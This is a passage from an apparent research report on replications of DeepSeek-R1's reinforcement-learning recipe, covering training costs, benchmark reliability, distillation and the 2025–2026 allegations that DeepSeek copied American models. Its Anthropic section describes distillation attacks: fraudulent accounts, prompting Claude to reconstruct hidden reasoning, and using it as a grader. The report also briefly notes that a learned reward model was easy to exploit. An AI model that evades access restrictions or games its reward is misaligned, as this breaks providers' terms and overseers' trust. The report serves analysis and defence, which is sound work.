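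Other small projects followed within days. By 2 February, Philipp Schmid had written a tutorial, Mini-R1, that used GRPO on the same puzzle, and Will Brown had produced a training curve with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Hugging Face had also added GRPO to TRL, its free software library for training language models. Programmers could then start a GRPO run with a short script instead of implementing the formula themselves.

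### A university project that had started before R1

On day 5, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) published the first results with real mathematics problems. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and ran PPO on 8,000 problems from MATH. The model generated eight responses per problem, and a rule checked the final answer in each.

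The average score over five mathematics tests rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. As a control, the team fine-tuned the same base model to imitate solutions to the same 8,000 problems, and its average fell to 26.5%. The RL model did about as well as another 7-billion-parameter model trained with 150,000 RL problems and a reward model. The base model tended to add computer code to its solutions, but soon stopped doing so during RL, which made its answers shorter at first. The answers then grew steadily and began to include reflections on the model's own work.

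The work by Zeng and colleagues took longer than five days, because they had run many of the experiments before R1 came out. They had independently settled on nearly the same simple method, with PPO in place of GRPO. The Chinese company Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Its technical report was more detailed than DeepSeek's, according to Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, but the model had less impact. Zeng and colleagues point out that Kimi k1.5 also used simple RL, without tree search or process reward models.

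At least three groups in China had reached the same basic idea by January 2025, all after OpenAI's o1 had shown that RL on reasoning traces worked. Even without DeepSeek's report, a team that read widely could have learned the outline from Moonshot the same day and from HKUST the same week. DeepSeek's report made the idea famous and showed that it worked at a much larger scale, which probably persuaded many more people to try it.

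### DeepScaleR and the price of starting from scratch

In February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 43.1% on AIME 2024. They trained it on about 40,000 contest problems, which took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours and cost $4,500.

They saved money by starting with a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. It was the smallest of six such models and already scored 28.8%. They also limited answers to 8,000 tokens at first, then to 16,000 from step 1,040 and 24,000 from step 1,520, so most of the training used relatively short, cheap answers. The team estimates that repeating DeepSeek's procedure directly, with about 8,000 steps and a limit of at least 32,000 tokens per answer, would have taken at least 70,000 A100 hours even for a model this small. At the same hourly price, that comes to about $83,000.

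Luo and colleagues announced that DeepScaleR had surpassed o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, in contest mathematics. They list o1-preview at 40.0%, but OpenAI reported 45%, which would put DeepScaleR slightly behind. Within five months of o1-preview's release, a model that fits on a laptop had at least come close to its score.

Other teams have obtained similar results from the same starting model. In *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached 42.3% with different problems and a different schedule. NVIDIA ran the DeepScaleR recipe in its own training software and also passed 40%. These independent checks make DeepScaleR's gain one of the more reliable results, because few early replications have had them.

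### Open-Reasoner-Zero and the match at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek's published scores for its RL run on Qwen2.5-32B gave outsiders a fair target, because they could start from the same weights. Researchers at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University aimed at it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which uses ordinary PPO and rewards only correct answers. On day 29, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) reported that it had beaten DeepSeek's run on GPQA Diamond. By day 70 they had more than doubled the training data, and the new version was ahead on three tests:

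| Test | DeepSeek's run (%) | Open-Reasoner-Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 55.5 |

After 1,100 of 1,200 training steps, the team selected about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and trained on those alone for the last 100 steps. This raised the AIME score from about 41% to about 48%, according to the project's model card, *Open Reasoner Zero 7B* (2025). DeepSeek's report describes no similar stage, so the team matched the score partly with a technique of its own.

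The Open-Reasoner-Zero team claims to have needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but its steps used more answers. Each used 8,192 (64 for each of 128 questions), compared with 512 for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek also used 512 answers per step for its 32-billion-parameter run, Open-Reasoner-Zero generated more answers in total, about 9.8 million compared with roughly 6 million.

The smaller versions did much worse. With the same method, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% on AIME 2024 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.5%. HKUST's 7-billion-parameter starting model, which was specialised in mathematics, had scored 16.7% before any RL. A group that can afford only small models therefore depends heavily on someone else having prepared a good starting model.

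The 32-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, rose from 55.1% to 74.4%, which suggests that the training improved more than contest mathematics. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 69.2%. Base models often lose points on such tests by formatting answers badly, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

### Training spread across the internet

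Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used RL to test whether scattered computers could train a model together. RL suits this better than pretraining because most of the work is generating answers, which computers can do separately without exchanging data at every step.

For INTELLECT-2, which the company released in May 2025, contributors in different places ran copies of the model and sent in its answers. Software checked that each contributor had run the right model. A central group of GPUs then updated the weights and sent them out for the next round, while contributors kept generating answers with slightly outdated copies.

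INTELLECT-2's training system worked, but the model barely improved on its starting point, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained heavily with RL. The AIME 2024 score rose by about two points. INTELLECT-2 is therefore better evidence about infrastructure than about DeepSeek's training method. A developer without a large data centre could collect much of the computing power for RL this way, but would still need a pretrained model.

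### Open-R1's three steps and its public logbook

Hugging Face had the most ambitious plan, a three-step project called Open-R1. The first step was to train small models on R1's traces and match DeepSeek's own small models. The second was to repeat the pure RL that produced R1-Zero, and the third was to turn a base model into a finished reasoning model in several stages, as DeepSeek did with R1. TechCrunch (2025) reported that the company wanted to replicate R1 "in a few weeks" using its 768 H100 GPUs. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it might be difficult to come close to the original.

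In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that the team had set out to test DeepSeek's claims and found that "they are true", according to Tech Brew's *What DeepSeek has meant for open model developers* (2025). By then the team had rerun benchmarks on DeepSeek's small models and trained its own models on R1's traces. It had hardly begun its main attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's training, so Wolf's statement is weak evidence for DeepSeek's account of that training.

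The project completed its first step on 26 May 2025, 126 days after R1's release. A year later, Hugging Face still did not list either of the other two steps as complete.

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, posting as lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, recorded some of the difficulties in a public logbook. Tunstall aimed to match DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B and started with trials on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the first days, Tunstall found a serious bug in the reward program. It could not read some reference answers, even ones as simple as "6", and in those cases it gave full marks whatever the model answered.

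Plain GRPO then became unstable, with answers growing uncontrollably long midway through training. Making four updates from each batch, instead of one, sped up learning by about 1.5 times, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish. Its solution to one puzzle began sensibly and turned into pages of unconnected words. To Tunstall's surprise, removing the drift penalty made training more stable. Excluding cut-off answers also helped. The strict version of the format reward was too hard for the model to learn, and a gentler version destabilised training until Tunstall reduced its weight.

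After all these repairs, the rewards on the training problems rose steadily, but the scores on AIME and MATH-500 rose and then fell. Removing the easier training problems reduced the decline. With the problems that ByteDance had published for DAPO, both the rewards and the test scores improved.

Hugging Face has experienced engineers and a large cluster, but even with DeepSeek's January report it had to spend weeks on trial and error with a small model. Later teams have an easier start because Hugging Face was adding its fixes to TRL as it worked, so other developers could get them with a software update.

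### What the first hundred days had in common

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that outside teams trained with RL. Its tables show that these teams needed little of DeepSeek's exact procedure. Only five models used GRPO without a new name or major change, three used PPO, and the rest used variants. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the algorithms don't differ much in theory.

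The choice of training problems seems to matter more. Successful teams removed questions that a program could not check reliably and kept those that the model solved some of the time. This fits GRPO, which learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results. Ji and colleagues tested this by training the same small model on three sets of problems. It learned best from problems it could already solve in some attempts but not all. On the hardest set, where its average reward started at 0.17, it often produced no right answer to learn from.

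The teams disagreed on other details. Several dropped the drift penalty, but two kept it and still reported large gains. Tunstall found it essential to exclude cut-off answers, while the Chinese company Skywork found that excluding them didn't help in its later training and left them in. These disagreements probably reflect different models, data and length limits, and they mean a new team can't simply copy one project's settings.

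By my count from the survey's tables, 14 of the 15 models were built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Four of those 14 started from versions that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. Only Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, trained its own base model, and its model scored unusually high for its size. A later section covers how much the base model contributes.

The replications often used existing software too. The Berkeley group used veRL, a free library for RL on language models, and StepFun built on another, OpenRLHF. The speed of the replications therefore depended on the strong open base models, working RL software, and large collections of mathematics problems with known answers that were already available in January 2025. Five years earlier, the methods would have spread much more slowly. A less cautious developer can download the same models, software and problems as easily as a university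 can.

### How far to trust the scores

Each of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 percentage points. HKUST's AIME scores are all whole numbers of problems, which suggests that the model attempted each one once. If so, 33.3% means 10 out of 30, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.333 \times 0.667}{30}} \approx 8.6\ \text{points}$$

The rise from 5 solved problems to 10 could partly be luck. The survey reports 36.7% for the same model, which is one more solved problem. HKUST's result is convincing mainly because the score on the 500-problem MATH test rose from 52.4% to 77.2%, far more than chance could explain.

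Averaging 64 attempts per problem keeps the random error in the score to at most about 1.1 points, but the same model can still score differently when different groups test it. When Hugging Face retested the largest model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, it scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, compared with the 70.0% that DeepSeek reported. Hugging Face attributes such gaps to the number of attempts, which DeepSeek gave only as between 4 and 64. Given a seven-point gap between two tests of the same weights, Open-Reasoner-Zero's lead of 1.1 points looks like a tie, and DAPO's lead of three points is not much more reliable.

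The survey gives both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 scores for seven of the replication models, and all seven scored 10 to 18 points lower on the 2025 contest. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 several months after the 2024 contest, so its pretraining text could have included the problems. The 2025 contest may also have been harder for small models. The 2025 scores are the safer guide to how well these models can solve unfamiliar problems.

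Selecting which saved version of a model to report adds another bias. A training run produces many versions, and Tunstall's experience shows why a team might prefer an earlier one to the last. If a team tested ten equally good versions, each with a random error of two points, and reported the best score, luck alone would add about three points on average. I know of no evidence that any of these teams did this, but few describe how they chose the version they reported.

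The larger problem is that failures rarely get published. Zhang and colleagues chose competitive projects for their tables, so the 15 successes can't be used to estimate how many attempts failed. DeepSeek itself had failed to get meaningful results on AIME from two small base models. The public record therefore shows that skilled teams could make the method work within weeks, but not how likely an average team was to succeed.

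### Whether anyone has repeated the full-scale run

The survey's largest replication has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. Within about a hundred days of R1's release, models larger than that replication had passed R1's score of 79.8% on AIME 2024. ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 reached 86.7% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached 85.7%. Both companies used RL with verifiable rewards, but with their own base models and data, and neither set out to reproduce DeepSeek's run.

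No one has published a repeat of R1-Zero's training, and computing time alone can't explain why. Hugging Face's 768 GPUs could have supplied the 101,000 GPU hours it used in less than six days.

The engineering was harder. In the first week of Open-R1, Hugging Face found that 16 H100s could hold R1 but ran out of memory when generating more than eight answers at a time. With 32 GPUs, the limit rose to 32 answers. DeepSeek's training needed batches of 8,192 answers, so at that rate even 512 GPUs would have needed 16 rounds for each batch. The system also has to switch between generating answers and updating 671 billion weights. DeepSeek had built its own software for this but did not release it with R1.

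Teams also had little to gain from repeating the run, since one with the skill to do so could get a better model by applying the same method to a newer base model. A company or government that repeated it privately would have no reason to announce it.

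## Copying reasoning traces from one model to another

A team can build a reasoning model without RL if it has access to an existing one. The existing model, the teacher, answers a large set of questions, and the team trains another model, the student, to imitate the answers. Developers call this distillation. DeepSeek used it to make the six small models it released with R1, and American companies and officials accuse DeepSeek of using it on American models.

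### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. With reasoning models, developers usually work from the teacher's text alone, so they only need to be able to send the teacher questions. The teacher answers each question several times, and the developers discard the wrong answers and fine-tune the student on the rest.

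In distillation, the student gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it gets a single reward for an answer of several thousand tokens. If a small model fails all 16 attempts at a hard question, it learns nothing from them under GRPO, but it can still learn from a teacher's correct solution. The student also doesn't have to generate text during training, which is the slow and difficult part of RL.

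DeepSeek's collection of 804,745 examples contains about 4.3 billion tokens. Using the earlier rule of six operations per parameter and token, one pass through it with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.3 \times 10^{9}) \approx 8.3 \times 10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached while training V3, that is about 670 GPU hours, or $1,340 at $2 per hour. Several passes would cost only a few thousand dollars. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU hours, but training on that scale is needed only once, to create the teacher.

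### DeepSeek's six small models

DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 examples it used in the third stage of R1's training. The table gives their single-try scores in percent from *DeepSeek-R1*, with R1 and GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
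| Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, 671B | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

In mathematics and contest programming, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model beats the best closed models that don't reason at length, a result DeepSeek calls remarkable. Its Codeforces rating was 954, compared with GPT-4o's 759. But it scored far below GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench and on science questions, where its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond isn't much better than the 25% expected from guessing. A small model seems to learn from traces how to work through a problem, but it can't get much of a larger model's knowledge from them.

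DeepSeek describes the training examples as R1's output, but it also reports that most of the reasoning traces came from Dev2, the version of R1 after the first RL stage. The 32-billion-parameter student model nearly matched Dev2's score of 74.0% on AIME 2024, but was further behind its score of 70.7% in science.

DeepSeek trained the small models without RL. It expected RL to improve them considerably but left that for others to try, and the DeepScaleR team soon did. R1's reward for harmlessness came in its last RL stage, so the small models also did not receive that part of its safety training.

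### Distillation against RL at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek compared the two methods on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. It ran RL directly on one copy and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

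The gap on AIME is nearly eight of the 30 problems, too large to be due to chance. The distilled model scored higher with a single try than the RL model did with a majority vote over 64 tries.

DeepSeek may have had little reason to perfect an RL run that served only as a comparison, but other groups' RL runs also scored well below the distilled models. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, which started from the same weights as DeepSeek's run, reached only 48 to 50%. ByteDance later reached 60.4% with a newer RL method called VAPO, still 12 points below the distilled model. At 7 billion parameters, HKUST's RL run and DeepSeek's distillation both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reached 33.3% and 55.5%, respectively.

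Xiaomi's result is the main evidence that a small model can do as well without distillation. The company pretrained its own 7-billion-parameter base model and then reached 56.4% with RL alone, slightly more than DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. A team that can prepare a very good base model may therefore not need a teacher model. Distillation was cheaper and better for most teams, which can't prepare such a base model.

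The release of R1's weights may have mattered more than the report, because a team can train its own model on R1's reasoning traces without knowing how DeepSeek trained R1. Even a team that could never get RL to work on a large model can download R1, run it on rented chips and generate as many traces as it wants. No API provider can see its requests or close its account. The team can also skip this work and download one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

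Distillation is a way to catch up with existing models, but a developer that wants a model better than any available teacher still needs RL or something like it. None of the student models described here reached R1's score on AIME 2024.

### Open collections of R1's traces

DeepSeek did not publish its 800,000 training examples, so others made their own. Zhang and colleagues describe eight such collections, nearly all built from R1's traces, in their survey of the first hundred days after R1's release.

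| Collection | Examples | Student | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.7 |
| AM | 1.4 million | Qwen2.5, 72B | 76.5 |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 73.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 57.1 |

Two outside teams matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model within about three months, and a larger student trained on the AM collection outperformed it. Light-R1 used a tenth of the data, selected for difficulty. The Light-R1 team ran the small DeepScaleR model on a million mathematics problems, kept those it usually got wrong, and had R1 solve them. For a second round of training, the team kept only about 3,000 problems that were hard even for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Light-R1 also scored 64.3% on AIME 2025, so memorised problems can't explain most of its result.

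Hugging Face took a simpler approach with OpenR1-Math-220k, having R1 write two to four solutions to each of 220,000 problems from a public collection. A program checked most of the answers, and a Llama model judged another 12%. A model trained on the best 94,000 problems performed better than one trained on the larger set, perhaps because the other problems were too easy. OpenThoughts, with 114,000 examples, added science, programming and puzzles. Unit tests checked the code, and a language model checked the mathematics and puzzles.

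Checking the answers wasted many traces. Bespoke-Stratos, a dataset of 17,000 examples, kept only 25% of R1's traces when a rule checked the answers, but 73% when GPT-4o-mini judged them instead. Most of the difference presumably came from correct answers in a format the rule couldn't parse.

The smallest collections gave the most surprising results. Muennighoff and colleagues built s1K-1.1 by filtering 59,000 questions from 16 sources for quality, difficulty and variety, then pairing each of the 1,000 that remained with a trace from R1. LIMO selected 817 problems from tens of millions, with solutions from human experts and several models, including R1. A student model trained on those 817 examples scored higher on AIME 2024 than ByteDance's DAPO model, which was trained with thousands of RL steps.

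That comparison makes LIMO look better than it should, because its student was a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and solve problems. Increasing the number of examples from 817 to Light-R1's 79,000 also added 16 points. Still, a thousand traces of 5,000 tokens each take up only about 20 megabytes, so a company trying to stop others from copying its model's reasoning would have to notice very small amounts of traffic.

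MATH-500 scores are less reliable than the others because Light-R1 found some of the benchmark's problems in several public datasets, including OpenThoughts and OpenR1-Math-220k. Many datasets also draw on the same public source of problems, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

### The accusation about V3 and R1

Within days of R1's release, DeepSeek faced accusations that it had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft's security researchers had seen people take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024, and believed those people might be linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI, which forbids customers from using its output to build competing models, said it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".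 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this but didn't describe any.

A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded later in 2025 that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, reminded the committee of this conclusion in testimony.

If the accounts did belong to DeepSeek, the timing is consistent with distillation, since the company was then preparing V3 and R1. But large-scale use of a rival's model doesn't prove distillation. For example, DeepSeek used GPT-4o to grade answers in R1's safety tests, one of which had 9,330 questions. Only OpenAI and Microsoft have the logs that could show what the accounts were used for.

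The strongest version of the charge, that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning, also has a technical difficulty. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from users, so a customer could have collected its answers and summaries but not the text that a student model would need to imitate. R1-Zero's RL used no example traces, and the many small replications confirm that RL can produce long reasoning without a teacher model's traces, at least with Qwen's base models.

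OpenAI's models could have helped in other ways. Their answers could have ended up in V3's pretraining text or in its training examples of writing and general conversation. DeepSeek reused some of those examples for R1.

### What companies and officials alleged in 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continued efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo's report for Reuters, OpenAI said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and reached its models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests. According to Taipei Times (2026), the memo was about training R1's successor. It is therefore weak evidence about R1.

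Eleven days later, Anthropic published the first detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's share was about 1%, but its requests were unusually well chosen, if Anthropic's description is right. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. This produces a usable trace even when the model's real one is hidden. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, making it a reward model for RL. Grading is a weak point of the R1 recipe, because no program can check an essay and DeepSeek's own learned reward model had proved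 easy to exploit. A third group asked for safe ways to answer politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its models to avoid censored topics.

Judging by LIMO's results with 817 examples, 150,000 exchanges could make a real difference to a model, but it isn't known whether they did. Jacob Klein of Anthropic called the three companies' gains "substantial," but Fox News reported that Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely. Anthropic also hasn't dated the DeepSeek exchanges, so it isn't possible to tell from them what went into V3 or R1.

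Anthropic says it traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through request metadata. That would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic has published only totals, a description of its methods and one approximate prompt. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and it used the statement to argue for chip export controls it has long supported.

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to share information about distillation attempts with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to Security Management. The State Department also sent a cable about the risks of using models distilled from American ones. The cable was meant to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", as quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

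The broadest accusation came on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies name six companies and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They say DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had used the results to train V3 and R1.

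The agencies' account doesn't fit the original V3 and R1 well. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but at least eight of the 12 came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after that period. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they don't say so.

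The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the most obvious teacher model for the first R1. The abilities that the agencies say DeepSeek extracted are mostly things like legal work, several kinds of writing and question answering, rather than the contest mathematics and programming R1 became known for.

The agencies also call the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said that the figure excluded research and data. Fees for the distilled data would barely have changed the figure, since a billion tokens at an assumed $10 per million would cost $10,000. If the allegation of copying is true, the main cost it leaves out is the money American companies spent developing the copied models.

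### DeepSeek's answers

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg in January 2025. Its fullest answer is in the expanded R1 paper, where it acknowledges that V3's pretraining text contained answers generated by OpenAI's models and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. But it says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's output in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, when developers often switch to their most carefully chosen data.

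This explanation is plausible, because by 2024 the web was full of text from ChatGPT and any developer that collected web text would have picked some up. But the passage covers only pretraining, and a developer who had deliberately collected a rival's answers would more naturally use them in fine-tuning. DeepSeek says it used R1-Zero, Dev2 and V3 to generate most of the reasoning examples for fine-tuning. It doesn't name the model that rewrote the first reasoning traces in a conversational tone, and it gives little detail about the examples it reused from V3. So the paper contains no general denial that OpenAI's output reached R1 through fine-tuning.

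DeepSeek successfully ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before o1. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on text from o1, though older OpenAI models could still have helped.

A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry responded to the September advisory by calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate when a company distils its own models. The dispute is over whether DeepSeek broke other companies' terms and evaded their restrictions to get their models' output.

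DeepSeek's admission about its web data is the only part of this account that the company has confirmed. The claims about OpenAI's interface, Claude and the 12 American models rest on records that nobody outside the companies and agencies has been able to examine. Because several accusers have separate records, it is more likely that DeepSeek collected American models' output at some point, particularly after R1. The case that this output was essential to the first R1 is much weaker.

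### How copying would change the lesson

If American models contributed a good deal to V3 and R1, DeepSeek's costs show what a skilled team could do in 2024 with access to stronger models, not what it could do alone. In that case, a team with the published method but no such access would probably achieve less.

That correction matters less for teams that started after January 2025, because they can download R1 for free and, with DeepSeek's permission, use it to get something similar to whatever DeepSeek may have needed from OpenAI. The accusation is therefore more relevant to how independent DeepSeek was than to how easily others can follow it.

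A leading company's ability to slow its rivals depends largely on whether they need its output. If they do, it can close accounts, hide traces or keep its best models to itself. If they mostly need a method and a good base model, these measures won't hold them back for long. Anthropic argues that copying strengthens the case for chip controls, because distilling at scale also takes advanced chips. That may be true of RL with Claude as the judge, which requires the student to generate millions of answers. The argument is weak for simple imitation, because one pass through DeepSeek's whole collection takes a 32-billion-parameter student about 670 GPU hours.

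## Experiments on what the reasoning recipe depends on

DeepSeek credits R1-Zero's success to a capable base model, hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power. The base model is by far the most expensive of these, so the recipe's value to others depends on how much of the reasoning ability comes from it. The recipe is useful to anyone if RL creates the ability, but of little use without a good base model if RL mainly brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

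### Habits that Qwen had and Llama lacked

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, on the Countdown number puzzle. They gave both models the same training, 250 steps of PPO using the Berkeley group's TinyZero code. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

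The researchers suspected that four habits explained the difference: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, splitting a problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. They used GPT-4o-mini to look for these habits in the models' answers. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, and more often than even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. RL can only reinforce a habit that appears in some successful answers, so it had little to reinforce in Llama.

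To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After this "priming", Llama matched or beat Qwen in RL. Two control datasets replaced the reasoning with either an empty trace or placeholder tokens as long as the real traces. With those, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached the wrong answer worked as well as correct ones.

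Priming on Countdown might have taught Llama a trick that works only in that game. The team therefore also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text. They selected text that showed the four habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite it as questions, thoughts and answers. After RL, this version did about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on similar text without the habits improved little. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on that much text once would take less than ten minutes on one of DeepSeek's chips. Adding the missing habits therefore took little compute, but it required help from stronger models, and the team measured the benefit on only one puzzle.

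### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the Dr. GRPO algorithm, gave V3's base model 500 questions from MATH in the template that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Some of the answers already contained words such as "Aha" and "wait", and one included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. The behaviour in DeepSeek's "aha moment" therefore existed before RL, although RL made it much more common.

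In the same experiments, the prompt strongly affected a base model's starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests with the bare question, 26.5% with Alibaba's chat template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1 template. RL brought the 1.5-billion-parameter version to about 40% whichever template Liu and colleagues used. That was 32 points above its starting score with the R1 template, but only 7 points above its score on bare questions. Some of the improvement that replication projects reported may therefore have come from the model getting used to an unfamiliar format.

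With Alibaba's template, training on simple school problems nearly doubled the small model's score on much harder tests. Those problems can't have taught it competition mathematics, so it presumably had most of that ability already. Llama 3.2 gained very little from RL at first, but it gained much more after Liu and colleagues had trained it further on mathematical text.

### The same training on ten base models

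The Hong Kong group that had published a replication five days after R1's release then ran GRPO on ten base models with the same settings (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *SimpleRL-Zoo*). Each model trained on about 8,000 problems and received a reward only for correct answers. The table shows scores in percent before and after RL. The AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts, and the last column is the average of six mathematics tests.

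| Base model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 36.7 → 49.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 12.1 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.7 → 74.4 | 0.1 → 4.2 | 18.5 → 36.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 0.5 → 13.1 | 27.6 → 49.6 |
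| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 | 37.2 → 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 0.3 → 15.6 | 40.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6 → 94.4 | 3.4 → 14.2 | 43.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 | 45.9 → 61.9 |

Every model improved, so the gains aren't limited to Qwen. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the weakest ones improved mostly on easy problems. Llama's score on GSM8K, the set of school problems, doubled, while its AIME score stayed at 0.2%.

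Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model is the best evidence here that RL can produce a habit the base model barely had. GPT-4o classified its answers, and the share with checking or backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50%. But even a rate near zero may give RL enough examples to learn from. Zeng and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, or 64,000 in one pass through the data, so if only one in a thousand had included a check, RL would have had 64 examples. The larger Qwen models checked their work from the start and changed little. Mistral 7B's answers also grew longer, but they contained incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

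### Random rewards and leaked test questions

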